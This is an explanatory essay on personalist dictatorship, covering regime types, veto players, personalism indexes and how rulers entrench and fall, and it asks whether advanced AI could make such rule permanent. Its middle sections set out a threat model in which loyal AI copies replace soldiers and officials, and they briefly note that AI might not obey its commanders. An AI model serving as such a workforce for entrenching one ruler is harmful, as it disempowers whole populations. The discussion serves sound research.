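# How personalist rule changes the risk that advanced AI enables lasting power concentration

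## What is personalist rule, and how could it bear on AI and power?

Under personalist rule, one leader decides policy and appointments, and no party, army or court can reliably stop the leader. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq this way, and so did Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union after the purges of the 1930s. Personalisation is the process by which a leader takes power from the rest of the ruling group. It is a matter of degree, can be reversed, and can begin under an elected government as well as under a dictator.

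A personalist ruler, whom no institution can stop, still depends on many people, such as tax collectors, police officers, pilots and informers. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the work of skilled officials, analysts, engineers or soldiers. Current systems can do part of that work. Advanced AI might let a personalist ruler govern with far fewer people. How much difference that would make depends on what currently restrains these rulers.

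### Types of dictatorship

*How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines dictatorship as rule without fair, reasonably competitive elections through which citizens choose the people who make policy for them. By the book's count, dictatorships rule roughly 40 percent of the world's nations. A country can become a dictatorship without a coup. In Venezuela, the Chávez government was elected and then, between 2002 and 2005, intimidated the opposition, arrested its leaders and interfered with the media.

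They also distinguish the ruler from the regime, which is the set of basic rules, written or unwritten, for choosing leaders and policies. A regime can outlive many rulers, as the Communist Party's has in China and the Al Saud family's has in Saudi Arabia. If one general on a military council ousts another, the country has a new ruler but the same regime. The difference matters for any claim that AI will make dictatorship last, because a technology could keep one ruler in office until his death without helping his successor stay in power.

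*The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow, 2011) classifies dictatorships by who controls access to office and policy. In a dominant-party regime, a party controls both, and its politburo or central committee can constrain the leader. In a military regime, the officers share control, usually through a junta. Many of them command troops, so they can credibly threaten to depose the leader they put in charge. In a personalist regime, neither a party nor the military has control, and the ruler picks the inner circle. Geddes and colleagues describe monarchies as rule by a family. The monarch's brothers, uncles and sons often run the main ministries and the security services, and in extreme circumstances they can dismiss the monarch.

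A ruling body's power is better judged by whether its members hold their places independently of the leader than by its official name. Brazil's generals, for example, created a political party in 1966 but went on ruling as generals. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet party leadership could outvote him, and in 1964 they replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia also led a ruling party with an executive committee, but it could do little against him. He chose its members himself until 1967, and when the first internal elections split the committee along ethnic and regional lines, he brought it back under his control. Zambia nonetheless counts as a dominant-party dictatorship in this scheme, which is one reason to score personalism by degree as well as by type.

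### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis gives a general term for people who can block a leader. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. A constitution creates some veto players, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, and politics creates others, such as the parties in a coalition government. Large changes from existing policy become harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart and when each is more united internally.

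A country can have only one veto player and still be a democracy. Tsebelis puts Britain and Greece in that group because a single party there usually governs alone. A British government can pass almost any law it likes, but it can also lose the next election. Counting the bodies with a formal veto is not enough either. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, an extra veto player changes nothing if its preferences already lie among those of the others. Applied to dictatorships, the rule explains why a parliament full of the ruler's nominees is no obstacle, even if it has the constitutional right to refuse, since its members want what the ruler wants.

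### The two problems of dictatorship

A ruler without veto players can still fall. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* divides the dangers to a dictator into two problems. The problem of control is the conflict between the rulers and the mass of people they exclude from power. The problem of power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and the ruling elite, meaning the officials, officers, relatives and business figures whose support keeps the dictator in office. Both problems are harder in a dictatorship than elsewhere because no independent authority can hold the dictator and the elite to their bargains, and because either side may settle a dispute by violence.

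Dictators have been in far more danger from regime insiders than from the public. Svolik collected cases between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost office by unconstitutional means. He excluded elections, votes by a ruling body, hereditary successions and the many dictators who died naturally in office. The manner of exit was clear for 303 leaders. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, more than two thirds, and Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

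The problems also overlap. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered the Romanian security forces to disperse protesters. As the protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. The protesters were able to bring him down because the army stopped obeying him. Svolik argues from such cases that the weapons and organisation that let soldiers suppress the opposition also let them act against the regime, so a ruler who cannot survive without soldiers gives them leverage over him. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and under-equipped for this reason.

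A ruler whom no one can veto still depends on other people in this way. Frantz and Ezrow quote the political scientist Paul Lewis, who observed in 1978 that modern society and government are too complex for anyone to rule alone, however powerful. Other people have to collect the taxes, read the intercepted messages and drive the tanks. They have no say in policy, but each can work slowly, misreport or refuse, and if enough of them do so at once, the ruler's orders will not be carried out.

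### Do personalist rulers really lack internal checks?

Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still restrain them, if imperfectly, by threatening rebellion, from established autocrats, who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer make a credible threat. Formal committees do not determine which condition holds. China's rules of collective leadership bound Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose coalitions were evenly balanced, but failed to bind Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, whose personal followings eclipsed everyone else's. Established autocrats tend to leave office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle: a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

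Even established autocrats have not always felt safe from insiders. Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic and Hastings Banda of Malawi both thought the greatest danger came from their own entourage. Relatives and foreign patrons can matter too. Sultan Said bin Taimur had ruled Oman for 38 years when his son ousted him in 1970 for obstructing investment and development. The rest of the family had urged the son to act, and Britain supported him. Oman is a family monarchy, so this case is weaker evidence about personalist regimes, but many personalist rulers also have ambitious relatives and a foreign power that pays or protects them.

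Frantz and Ezrow explain why elites under a personalist ruler so rarely succeed in acting against him or her. An elite is more dangerous to a ruler when its members belong to a common organisation, which lets them bargain and plot together, and when they control troops. A junta has both advantages, while a politburo usually has only the organisation. A personalist ruler's followers owe their positions to the ruler individually and compete with one another for favour. A security chief may command armed men but has no safe way to find out who else would join a plot.

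Relatives, security chiefs and patrons can threaten a personalist ruler's survival, though they constrain policy only weakly. They cannot send a decree back for amendment, but they can conspire, at the risk of their lives, or withhold help at a bad moment. A prudent ruler will avoid measures that would drive the commander of the guard to conspire, which gives the commander some indirect influence over policy. Personalist rulers therefore face some checks, none of them reliable, and AI might weaken them.

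### Power concentration, lock-in and AI

Power concentration means that very few people can make the decisions that matter and the rest cannot remove them. A personalist dictatorship already fits that description within its own borders, but writers on AI mostly mean something larger. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a small group disempower a majority of people and entrench itself beyond meaningful challenge. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the standard is that a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Controlling one government, even for decades, would fall short of that standard, since no government today makes all those decisions.

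*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "lock-in" for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. For governments, it is more useful to apply a less demanding definition, in which lock-in is power concentration, or a set of policies or values, that has become very hard to reverse and may last for generations. Few personal dictatorships have come close to meeting even this definition.

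The argument that AI could change this starts from political scientists' observation that even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a case in which AI systems that follow the dictator's commands do this work instead, including as a police force and army of drones and robots. The threat of desertion would then disappear. Human supporters' loyalty can waver, but a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continue to replace its AI workforce from that copy. 80,000 Hours extends the argument to the wider population, whose strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines do the economic and military work. In Svolik's terms, replacing supporters would ease the problem of power-sharing, and weakening strikes and uprisings would ease the problem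 of control.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Their strength is a security apparatus that tracks and punishes people, but autonomous software crosses borders easily, cannot be deterred by prison, and may act against the regime in ways nobody planned. Automation would also leave the state with more redundant and disaffected citizens.

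Much of this disagreement is about the technical question of whether AI will reliably obey the person who commands it. If it will, the ruler gains a workforce that never defects. If it won't, the ruler has replaced subordinates whose motives were known with AI systems whose motives are not, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this prospect could deter power-seekers from using AI at all. In either case, citizens whose labour the state no longer needs are a danger to the ruler, though how great a danger depends on what they can still do to the state. No dataset yet measures the effect of advanced AI on personal rule, so both positions rest on theory and historical parallels.

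### Four steps from AI to lasting personal power

For a ruler to turn advanced AI into lasting personal power, four things have to happen.

1. The state obtains advanced AI, by building, buying or copying it, along with the computing power to run it at scale.
2. The ruler controls it personally, so that it answers to the ruler and not to a ministry, the general staff, a company or a foreign supplier.
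3. The ruler uses it against whatever checks remain, whether those are courts and party colleagues or only the commander of the guard.
4. The arrangement endures, through economic crises, wars and eventually the ruler's old age and death.

Stead and Hobbs describe a similar sequence of three parts, in which an actor acquires power through AI, disempowers the majority and becomes entrenched. Splitting the first part in two is useful for analyzing dictatorships, because a country can have excellent AI that its ruler does not control.

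Personalism may make some steps more likely and others less likely. A ruler without veto players can order a national AI programme overnight, and few people will be able to insist on sharing command of it. But such a ruler also tends to choose advisers for loyalty, sacrificing some competence, which makes a hard technical project less likely to succeed. The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later one, given the steps before it, so a weakness early on can cancel a strength later. Suppose, for illustration, that a personalist state has a 20 percent chance of obtaining advanced AI, and that its ruler would then have an 80 percent chance of controlling it personally. The chance of both is 16 percent. If a party-led state has a 60 percent chance of obtaining it, and its leader would then have a 25 percent chance of taking personal control,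 the chance of both is 15 percent. The combined chances are nearly equal, even though the two states differ widely at each step.

### How high the risk is, and how much AI adds

The level of risk in a country is the chance that lasting power concentration comes about there from any cause. The risk that AI adds is the difference between that chance and the chance in the same country without advanced AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance from 30 to 40 percent under an established autocrat, and from 5 to 25 percent under a leader who still has to bargain with a party and an army. The autocrat's country remains more dangerous, but AI adds 20 percentage points of risk in the other country, compared with 10 under the autocrat.

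AI may add less to the power of a ruler who already faces no veto than to that of a leader in a contested autocracy or a democracy, who has many more constraints to escape. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur outside formally authoritarian regimes. On that view, AI may add most to leaders' power in countries that are not dictatorships.

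The argument has limits, because the legislators, judges and party colleagues who give a leader more to gain from AI can also obstruct the second step. They can refuse the money, insist on joint command of the systems, or remove the leader before the systems are ready. A personalist ruler meets much less of this resistance and still has reasons to want AI. Even a ruler whom no one can veto has to worry about an army that might stop obeying, a plot within the family, and death.

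## How is personalism measured?

To study whether personalist governments behave differently, some researchers give each regime one label for its entire time in power, while others score the leader each year. The two methods can give different results for the same country.

### Labelling whole regimes

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set*, published in 2014, lists 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in independent countries with more than one million inhabitants. It covers 4,587 country-years, each describing one country in one year. A year counts as autocratic only if it meets positive criteria, so years of anarchy, foreign occupation or provisional government before a transition to democracy do not count.

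Under their rules, a dictatorship starts when someone gains executive power by means other than reasonably fair, competitive elections. It can also start when an elected government limits later competition, as Chávez's did in Venezuela, or when the military bans popular parties or dictates important policies to elected politicians. It ends when the incumbent side loses a competitive election and the winner takes office, or when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion puts a different regime in power. The ruling group can also end its own regime by changing the rules about who may lead.

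A coup can replace a leader without ending the regime, so researchers have to decide which coups count as regime changes. Geddes and colleagues record only a change of leader if the successor comes from the same inner circle, but a new regime if the incoming officers belong to a different ethnic group in a country where ethnicity is central to political conflict. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, half as long as the average regime, so treating the fall of a leader as the fall of the regime makes dictatorship look much more fragile than it is.

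Geddes and colleagues then classify each regime as one of the types already described, or as a hybrid, according to who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security apparatus. Coders supply facts, such as whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed, and Geddes and colleagues decide what those facts imply. In a rival dataset, Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland use a simpler test and count a dictatorship as military if its leader has ever served in the armed forces. Other researchers can replicate that test more easily, but it puts an unchecked strongman in the same class as a general whose colleagues can dismiss him.

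The main weakness of the labels is that each regime keeps the same one for as long as it lasts. Svolik objected that this makes it hard to say when a party or military dictatorship has become personalist, which can happen without the regime falling.

### Scoring a leader each year

For *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz built a yearly index of personalism from eight indicators. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda group these into four about the party and civilian government and four about the armed forces. The table applies them to Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Congo, later Zaire, from 1965 to 1997. The answers are illustrative and come from the general historical record, not the dataset.

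| Indicator | Early 1966 | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| High office depends on personal loyalty to the leader | No | Yes |
| The leader created a new support party after taking power | No | Yes |
| The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee | No | Yes |
| The party executive committee is absent or a rubber stamp | Yes (absent) | Yes |
| The leader personally controls the security apparatus | Debatable | Yes |
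| The leader promotes loyal officers or forces out others | No | Yes |
| The leader has created a guard, paramilitary unit or security force loyal to himself | No | Yes |
| The leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | No | Yes |

In early 1966 Mobutu owed his position to the army's high command, which had backed his coup a few months before. His prime minister, Léonard Mulamba, was a senior officer with a reputation of his own. Mobutu had no party until he founded one in 1967, and he later chose the members of its leading body. By the late 1980s he also had a presidential guard, recruited largely from his own ethnic group. High office had come to depend so heavily on his favour that in 1980 he could make Nguza Karl-i-Bond prime minister, three years after a court sentenced Nguza to death for treason.

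Coders can still disagree about some of the answers. Mobutu commanded the army in 1966, so a coder could defend a "yes" on the security apparatus. His best-known purge of officers was in 1978, and coders have to decide whether it still counts a decade later. The absent party committee is a harder problem because, as Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe the indicator, an absent committee counts the same as a rubber stamp. Mobutu therefore gets a "yes" for early 1966, when he had no party. By the same rule, a junta that governs collectively without a party gets one "yes" for personalism.

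All eight indicators concern a ruler's control over other people. A ruler who replaced officers with AI systems that obeyed only him could become much more powerful without changing any of the eight answers.

### From eight answers to one score

The simplest index would be the share of "yes" answers, but that would treat every indicator as equally informative. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, uses an item response model instead, a method that also serves to score school tests. The model assumes that each leader has some level of personalism, θ, which nobody can observe directly. The chance of a "yes" on a given indicator rises with θ:

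P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(θ − d)))

The number d is the level of personalism at which a "yes" is as likely as a "no". An indicator with a high d picks out only the most personalist leaders. The number b measures how sharply the indicator separates leaders above d from leaders below it. The model estimates b and d for each indicator, and θ for each leader in each year, by finding the values that best fit the whole pattern of answers. The published scores run from 0 to 1.

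Suppose, with invented numbers, that one indicator has b = 2 and another has b = 0.5, and that d is zero for both. On the first indicator, a leader with θ = 1 has an 88 percent chance of a "yes" and a leader with θ = −1 has a 12 percent chance, so a "yes" is about seven times as likely for the more personalist leader. On the second indicator, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so a "yes" is only 1.6 times as likely and changes the estimate much less. Two leaders with four "yes" answers each can therefore receive different scores.

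### Personalism, party and army

Wright applied this kind of analysis to dozens of features of dictatorships and found three dimensions: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Each regime has a position on all three, and its positions can change from year to year. A regime can therefore have both a strong ruling party and a strong personal ruler, at least for a time. A scheme that gives each regime one label can represent this combination only with a hybrid category.

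Wright also found that these dimensions are unrelated to the usual scales from democracy to autocracy. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, describe the Soviet Union after Stalin as fully autocratic but fairly institutionalised. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez had more open politics but far more concentrated power. Researchers who use a democracy score to measure personalism will therefore misclassify many countries.

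### Other ways to classify dictators

The political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies dictatorships by whether the ruling group can constrain the leader and whether the leader and that group are civilian or military. An unconstrained civilian such as Saddam Hussein is a boss, and an unconstrained officer such as Idi Amin is a strongman. Where the group can constrain its leader, a civilian regime is a machine, like the Soviet Union after Stalin, and a military one is a junta, like Argentina's from 1976 to 1983. The scheme is useful for studying war because it separates the effect of military rule from the effect of an unconstrained leader. Weeks scores constraint by the share of "yes" answers to the questions behind Geddes's original typology. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda object that this score hardly changes during a leader's tenure, so it would miss changes under someone like Mobutu.

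Gandhi and Sumner's 2020 index of power consolidation puts more weight on political office. Its inputs include how many posts the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold office and where the ruler's party came from. Blattman and colleagues note that it gives less weight to control over armed force than the eight-indicator index does and smooths the scores within each leader's tenure.

A different objection applies to both indexes. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that they give each institution the same meaning everywhere, as if a single party had the same effect with or without a powerful army beside it. They also leave out whether the elite can act together. Kaire's own measure covers 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017, lets the effect of each indicator vary between regimes, and combines two quantities:

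elite collective action = power-sharing + (elite cohesion × power-sharing)

If both quantities run from 0 to 1, an elite with a full share of power and full cohesion scores 2, and an equally powerful but divided elite scores 1. An elite with no share of power scores 0, however united it is. North Korea comes close to that case. Its ruling party holds nearly all the power that the leader does not, but the leader keeps so much that the party can do little with its unity. Kaire also quotes the former Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid, who recalled that his power grew as new political forces entered the regime, because the old guard could see that he had other options. An index based only on how widely a ruler shares power would have shown his power falling.

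### Democracies and their ruling parties

Most of the eight indicators would be of little use in a democracy, where leaders rarely create private guards or jail officers. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) looks mainly at the leader's relationship with their party. Its index covers 1991 to 2020 and has ten items. Eight record facts from before the leader took office, such as whether they founded the party, how long they had belonged to it, and whether they had held local or national posts with it. The other two are expert ratings of whether the party is a vehicle for its leader and whether the government portrays the leader as having extraordinary personal qualities.

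Whether the leader founded the party is among the most informative items. In the published estimates, the odds that a leader founded the party rise about 12-fold with each additional point on the personalism scale, while the odds that the leader had once held office as an independent rise only 1.7-fold.

The index deliberately relies on earlier facts. If it counted attacks on judges or journalists, a finding that personalist leaders undermine democracy would be true almost by definition. A leader's party history, by contrast, cannot result from what he or she later did in office. The drawback is that these eight items stay fixed throughout a leader's tenure, so only the two expert ratings can change if a leader becomes more personalist in power.

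*Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) narrows the subject to whether a ruling party exists to advance its leader's career and whether the leader has more control over it than other senior figures do. The study found that political polarisation rose after leaders with such parties won power, but found no effect on citizens' support for democracy. CNAS's book *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) uses the same data to argue that the spread of personalist parties is helping elected leaders to erode democracy. These scores cannot be compared with those for dictators because the indicators differ, so no single scale tracks a country as it changes from democracy to dictatorship, when a continuous measure would be most useful.

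### How well the measures agree

Blattman and colleagues compared six possible measures of personalism in dictatorships, after turning each into a yes-or-no variable. The correlations between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement. For eight measures of autocracy converted the same way, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. All six personalism measures agree on Augusto Pinochet's Chile, apart from some dates, but they disagree on China under Mao.

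The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalism measures. Telling a dictatorship from a democracy is easier than ranking dictatorships against one another, and three of the six proxies count formal constraints on any government and were not designed to measure personal rule. But the measures that were designed for this also disagree. The eight-indicator index correlates at only 0.13 with Gandhi and Sumner's index, and at 0.43 with the regime labels by the same three political scientists who built it.

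The choice of measure can change a result. Using Gandhi and Sumner's index, Blattman and colleagues found that national income was about 1 percent lower in personalist dictatorships than in other dictatorships in the first year after a transition. When they used the eight-indicator index, the difference was close to zero. A finding about personalist regimes is therefore more credible if it holds under several measures. A finding from one measure may apply only to the aspect of personal rule that the measure captures.

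### Secretive courts, monarchies and circular reasoning

Some of the disagreement arises because outsiders can see so little. A party committee that never opposes the leader may be a rubber stamp, or the leader may be dropping any proposal its members would resist, and the public record would look the same. A purge of officers is just as ambiguous, since the ruler may fear nobody or may have just survived a plot. V-Dem, a project that scores political systems by expert survey, typically has five or more experts rate each indicator, which guards against one person's error but helps less if they all rely on the same rumours. Bizzarro partly avoids this problem by measuring personalist leadership from cabinet records and biographical data on leaders, which are easier to check than the workings of an inner circle.

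The Gulf monarchies fit badly into almost every scheme. Geddes and colleagues put monarchies in a separate category, so a king cannot count as personalist however completely he dominates his family. They classify the last Shah of Iran's regime as a monarchy, even though they describe him as making basic decisions with a few advisers he had chosen himself. The yearly index also suits the Gulf monarchies poorly, because three of its eight indicators concern a party, which most Gulf rulers do not have, and none concerns the ruler's brothers and uncles, who are best placed to restrain him. Scores for these countries depend heavily on the other five indicators and on the rule that an absent party committee counts as a "yes".

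A measure of personalism can also include the outcome that researchers later want to explain. Magaloni, Chu and Min's index squares each leader's share of the regime's years in power and adds up the results. A ten-year-old regime scores 1 if one leader ruled throughout and 0.5 if two leaders ruled for five years each. Using this index to show that personalist leaders last longer would therefore be circular. Every new regime also starts with the maximum score, even if a committee runs it. Other indexes combine many existing measures, including executive corruption, so they cannot be used as evidence that personal rule causes corruption.

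The eight-indicator index has a milder form of the same problem. One of its indicators is the jailing and killing of officers, so the index partly measures repression itself. Researchers can test how much this affects the index's link with repression by removing that indicator and estimating the scores again. The regime labels may similarly affect findings about survival. Geddes and colleagues find that personalist regimes tend to fall when their leaders do. But they define a regime partly by its leadership group, and when that group consists of one man's followers, his fall is more likely to count as the end of the regime. This definition may explain some of the apparent fragility of personalist regimes after a leader's exit.

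### Which governments score high now?

The regime labels and the yearly index both stop in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became China's leader. They also predate Erdoğan's consolidation of power after the failed 2016 coup and the rise of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in Saudi Arabia.

A newer online dataset, also called *Personalism in Dictatorships*, covers more leaders, scoring 497 autocrats from 123 countries. Software codes 11 indicators from constitutions, Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Four concern power: a constitution without term limits, a presidency for life, relatives in government, and oaths of loyalty to the leader. The other seven concern the cult of the leader, such as statues, banknotes and public holidays. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it has serious biases. The software codes a missing Wikidata entry as a "no", so obscure dictators look less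 personalist than famous ones. Each leader gets one score for all his years in power, so the dataset can't be used to follow personalisation over time. A high score is also weak evidence that nobody can stop the leader, because a noble title counts as a grandiose title, and a king with relatives in the cabinet and his face on the banknotes will score high even if his family could remove him.

V-Dem's data are more current, with scores for 179 countries at the end of 2025. Its index of presidentialism measures how free the executive is from courts, auditors and other legal constraints. However, Blattman and colleagues found that this index correlated at only 0.23 with the eight-indicator index, so a country's score is a poor guide to whether party colleagues or generals could stop the leader. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes the United States as undergoing the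 most rapid "executive aggrandizement" in modern history. This judgement concerns weakening checks in a democracy and cannot be converted into a score on the scale for dictators.

The best available guide to present governments is the judgement of specialists, which is less systematic than a ranking. Blattman and colleagues count a few dozen personalist dictatorships, depending on the measure, and name Vladimir Putin and Xi as leaders who have systematically removed institutional checks. In 2021, Frantz and colleagues listed Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua, Erdoğan in Turkey and Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia as leaders who had consolidated personal control, and China as a formerly collegial regime moving the same way. The case for calling Russia and China personalist rests on what their leaders have visibly done to institutions, and would be stronger if someone applied the eight indicators to every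 year since 2010.

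## How do personalist rulers entrench themselves, and how do they fall?

Most dictators are weak when they take office. They owe their position to officers or party colleagues who could have chosen someone else, and who sometimes chose them because they seemed harmless. *How Dictatorships Work* describes how young independence leaders in Malawi recruited Hastings Banda, a doctor who had worked abroad for more than twenty years, as their presidential candidate. They assumed he had no long-term ambitions. Banda dismissed them from the cabinet, forced them into exile and ruled for more than thirty years.

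Holding office gives a new ruler the means to entrench himself. He can spend the state's taxes, export revenue and foreign aid, and fill government posts with his own people. He also has access to every security service's reports, so he knows more about his colleagues than they know about him.

### The steps to personal power

Islam Karimov, the last Communist Party leader of Soviet Uzbekistan, became its first president with the backing of the country's clans. These were regional patronage networks whose leaders distrusted one another and saw Karimov as their puppet. He had to make his strongest rival prime minister and then vice president.

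After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Karimov banned the Communist Party, seized its assets and founded a new party under his own leadership. Unlike the old party, the new one never controlled appointments, and Karimov vetted legislative candidates himself. He was then strong enough to abolish the vice presidency and arrest some of his rival's allies, whom the other clans did not defend.

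He took over the security forces at about the same time. He moved resources to a presidential guard, put an ally from his own clan in charge of internal security, and later set up a second security service so the two could report on each other. He also purged Russian officers from the army and promoted Uzbeks for their loyalty.

From the mid-1990s Karimov removed his original backers one at a time. Only Jurabekov, the most powerful clan leader, made him retreat. Karimov dismissed him in 1998 but took him back a few months later, after narrowly escaping an assassination attempt that people attributed to Jurabekov. He dismissed Jurabekov for good in 2004. About 200 families had grown rich under the early arrangement, but by then few people outside Karimov's family benefited. Karimov stayed in power until his death in 2016.

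Elected leaders can follow a similar path without a presidential guard. Richter, Llanos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion* that a chief executive can gain power by acquiring new authority or by escaping oversight. Either can happen when the government makes policy or when officials carry it out.

### Why allies give way

The clans could have removed Karimov if they had acted together. *How Dictatorships Work* attributes their failure to his bargaining with each clan separately. When he ruined one clan, the others could take over its posts and businesses. An ally who objected to a smaller share risked losing everything, so it made sense to accept even a small one. In a large ruling group, each member can also hope that someone else will take the risk of stopping the ruler, which makes joint action harder.

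In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models how small power grabs can add up. The ruler is tempted to take more power than his allies agreed to give him, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Each grab they leave unpunished makes him stronger, so a later coup is less likely to succeed.

In a hypothetical example, an ally's share of power is worth 10 to him. A successful coup would preserve that share, and a failed one would leave him with nothing. At first a coup has a 60 percent chance of success, so rebelling is worth 6 on average. If the ruler cuts the ally's share to 7, the ally is better off accepting. The ruler is now stronger and a coup would succeed only 40 percent of the time, so the ally will also accept a cut to 5. Once the chance of success falls to 20 percent, he will accept 3. If the ruler had cut the share from 10 to 3 at the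 start, the ally would have rebelled.

In Svolik's account, allies often fail to resist a ruler's first power grab because they cannot see clearly what the ruler is doing. A reshuffle may be a power grab or routine, and allies who launch a coup over a false alarm could be killed. After enough successful power grabs, no threat of a coup is credible, and the ruler has become an established autocrat.

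Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, since allies will notice a purge of the officer corps or a new presidential guard. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda argue more generally that personalism emerges when a dictator has some advantage over his allies. Several such advantages work even when everyone can see what the ruler is doing.

### Conditions that favour personalisation

Rulers can entrench themselves more easily when the group that founded the regime is divided. Geddes, Wright and Frantz could not measure unity directly, so in *How Dictatorships Work* they inferred it from facts from before the takeover. They took it as a sign of unity if the ruling party had already fought elections or a revolution. They counted the army as divided if the first dictator had ranked major or below, because senior officers in a disciplined army would not have taken orders from him. They also counted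 it as divided if an unarmed uprising had brought the regime to power, because a united army could have prevented that.

The table shows how the first leaders of these regimes fared. Gains are in points on the eight-indicator index of personalism, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Founding group | Leaders who gained personal power in their first three years | Average gain over the first decade |
|---|---|---|
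| Party that predates the regime | 32% | 0.09 |
| No such party | 47% | 0.16 |
| More united army | 38% | 0.12 |
| Highly divided army | 54% | 0.23 |

The indicators all predate the regime, so the ruler cannot have created these divisions while in power. But the indicators are rough proxies. Many of the countries with new parties and inexperienced officer corps were newly independent African states, which differed from older states in many other ways.

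Founding dictators who concentrate power early tend to stay in office longer. Those who scored in the top third of the index during their first three years lasted 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. This fits Svolik's model, but skill or popularity could also explain both the early concentration of power and the longer tenure.

A failed coup can speed up the process. It shows the ruler who is disloyal, and it gives the allies who stayed out of it a reason to accept his protection against the faction that attempted it. Between 1946 and 2010, dictators' scores rose by an average of 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and 0.06 in years when they survived one. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens survived an attempt in March 1971. Within about a month, he had brought in Guinean troops to protect him, paid his remaining soldiers to accept being disarmed,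 proposed a new paramilitary force and pushed through a constitution with a powerful presidency. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.59.

The coup may not have caused such a rise, since a ruler who is already grabbing power may provoke a coup. A stricter test compares 23 leaders who survived a coup with a group of leaders who had faced only successful coups, weighted so that the two groups' scores followed a similar path before the attempt. A year after it, the survivors scored 0.06 points higher. Failed assassinations and outbreaks of civil war had no comparable effect, so danger alone does not explain the result. Most of the rise was in control of the security forces, and it remained when the indicator for purges was removed. The long-run effect is smaller and statistically weak.

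Rising oil income is also associated with higher personalism, probably because a ruler with unearned money can pay supporters without sharing power. Foreign protectors can help too. Soviet sponsorship made it easier for client rulers to protect themselves against coups, and dictators with defence alliances are more likely to purge their elites. Foreign direct investment seems to have the opposite effect, since it is associated with fewer purges and less personal control of military promotions. Most studies of foreign support measured purges or protection against coups rather than personalism itself, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence on parties, armies and failed coups.

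### How long personal rule lasts, and how it ends

Geddes and colleagues put the median length of both personalist and military regimes at 8 years, compared with 14 for all dictatorships. They also estimated the chance that a regime or its leader, having survived until a given year, falls in that year. In personalist regimes, the chance is nearly the same for the regime and the leader. In military regimes, about 13 percent of regimes fall each year, but 16 to 20 percent lose their leader, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions. In monarchies, the figures are about 2 and 5 percent.

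Personalist regimes also end more violently, and their leaders fare worse afterwards. In the table, "coercion" means a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, rather than an election or a change of rules by insiders.

| Outcome | Personalist | Dominant-party | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes that end through coercion | Over 80% | Over 60% | Under half |
| Leaders exiled, jailed or killed after losing office | 69% | 37% | Between the two |
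| Leaders who escape these fates if democracy follows | 36% | 80% | 63% |
| Leaders who escape them if a new dictatorship follows | 16% | 36% | 37% |
| Chance that democracy follows, 1990–2010 | About 50% | About 67% | Higher still |

A personalist ruler who gives up power usually leaves behind no institution that could enforce a promise of immunity, whereas a general can hope that the army will protect him, and a party leader's party may go on to contest elections. The personalist ruler therefore has good reason to refuse to negotiate, and his opponents have more reason to use force.

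About a third of all dictatorships, personalist or not, end in a coup and about a quarter in an election, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of *How Dictatorships Work*. The threat from insiders changes as a ruler personalises power. PoliSciData, a site for teaching political statistics, summarises research by Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. At low levels of personalism, insiders stage coups that replace the leader and keep the regime. At middling levels, coups tend to target the whole regime. At high levels, even a coordinated coup is too risky, and rivals increasingly turn to assassination.

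### Loyal security forces and mass protest

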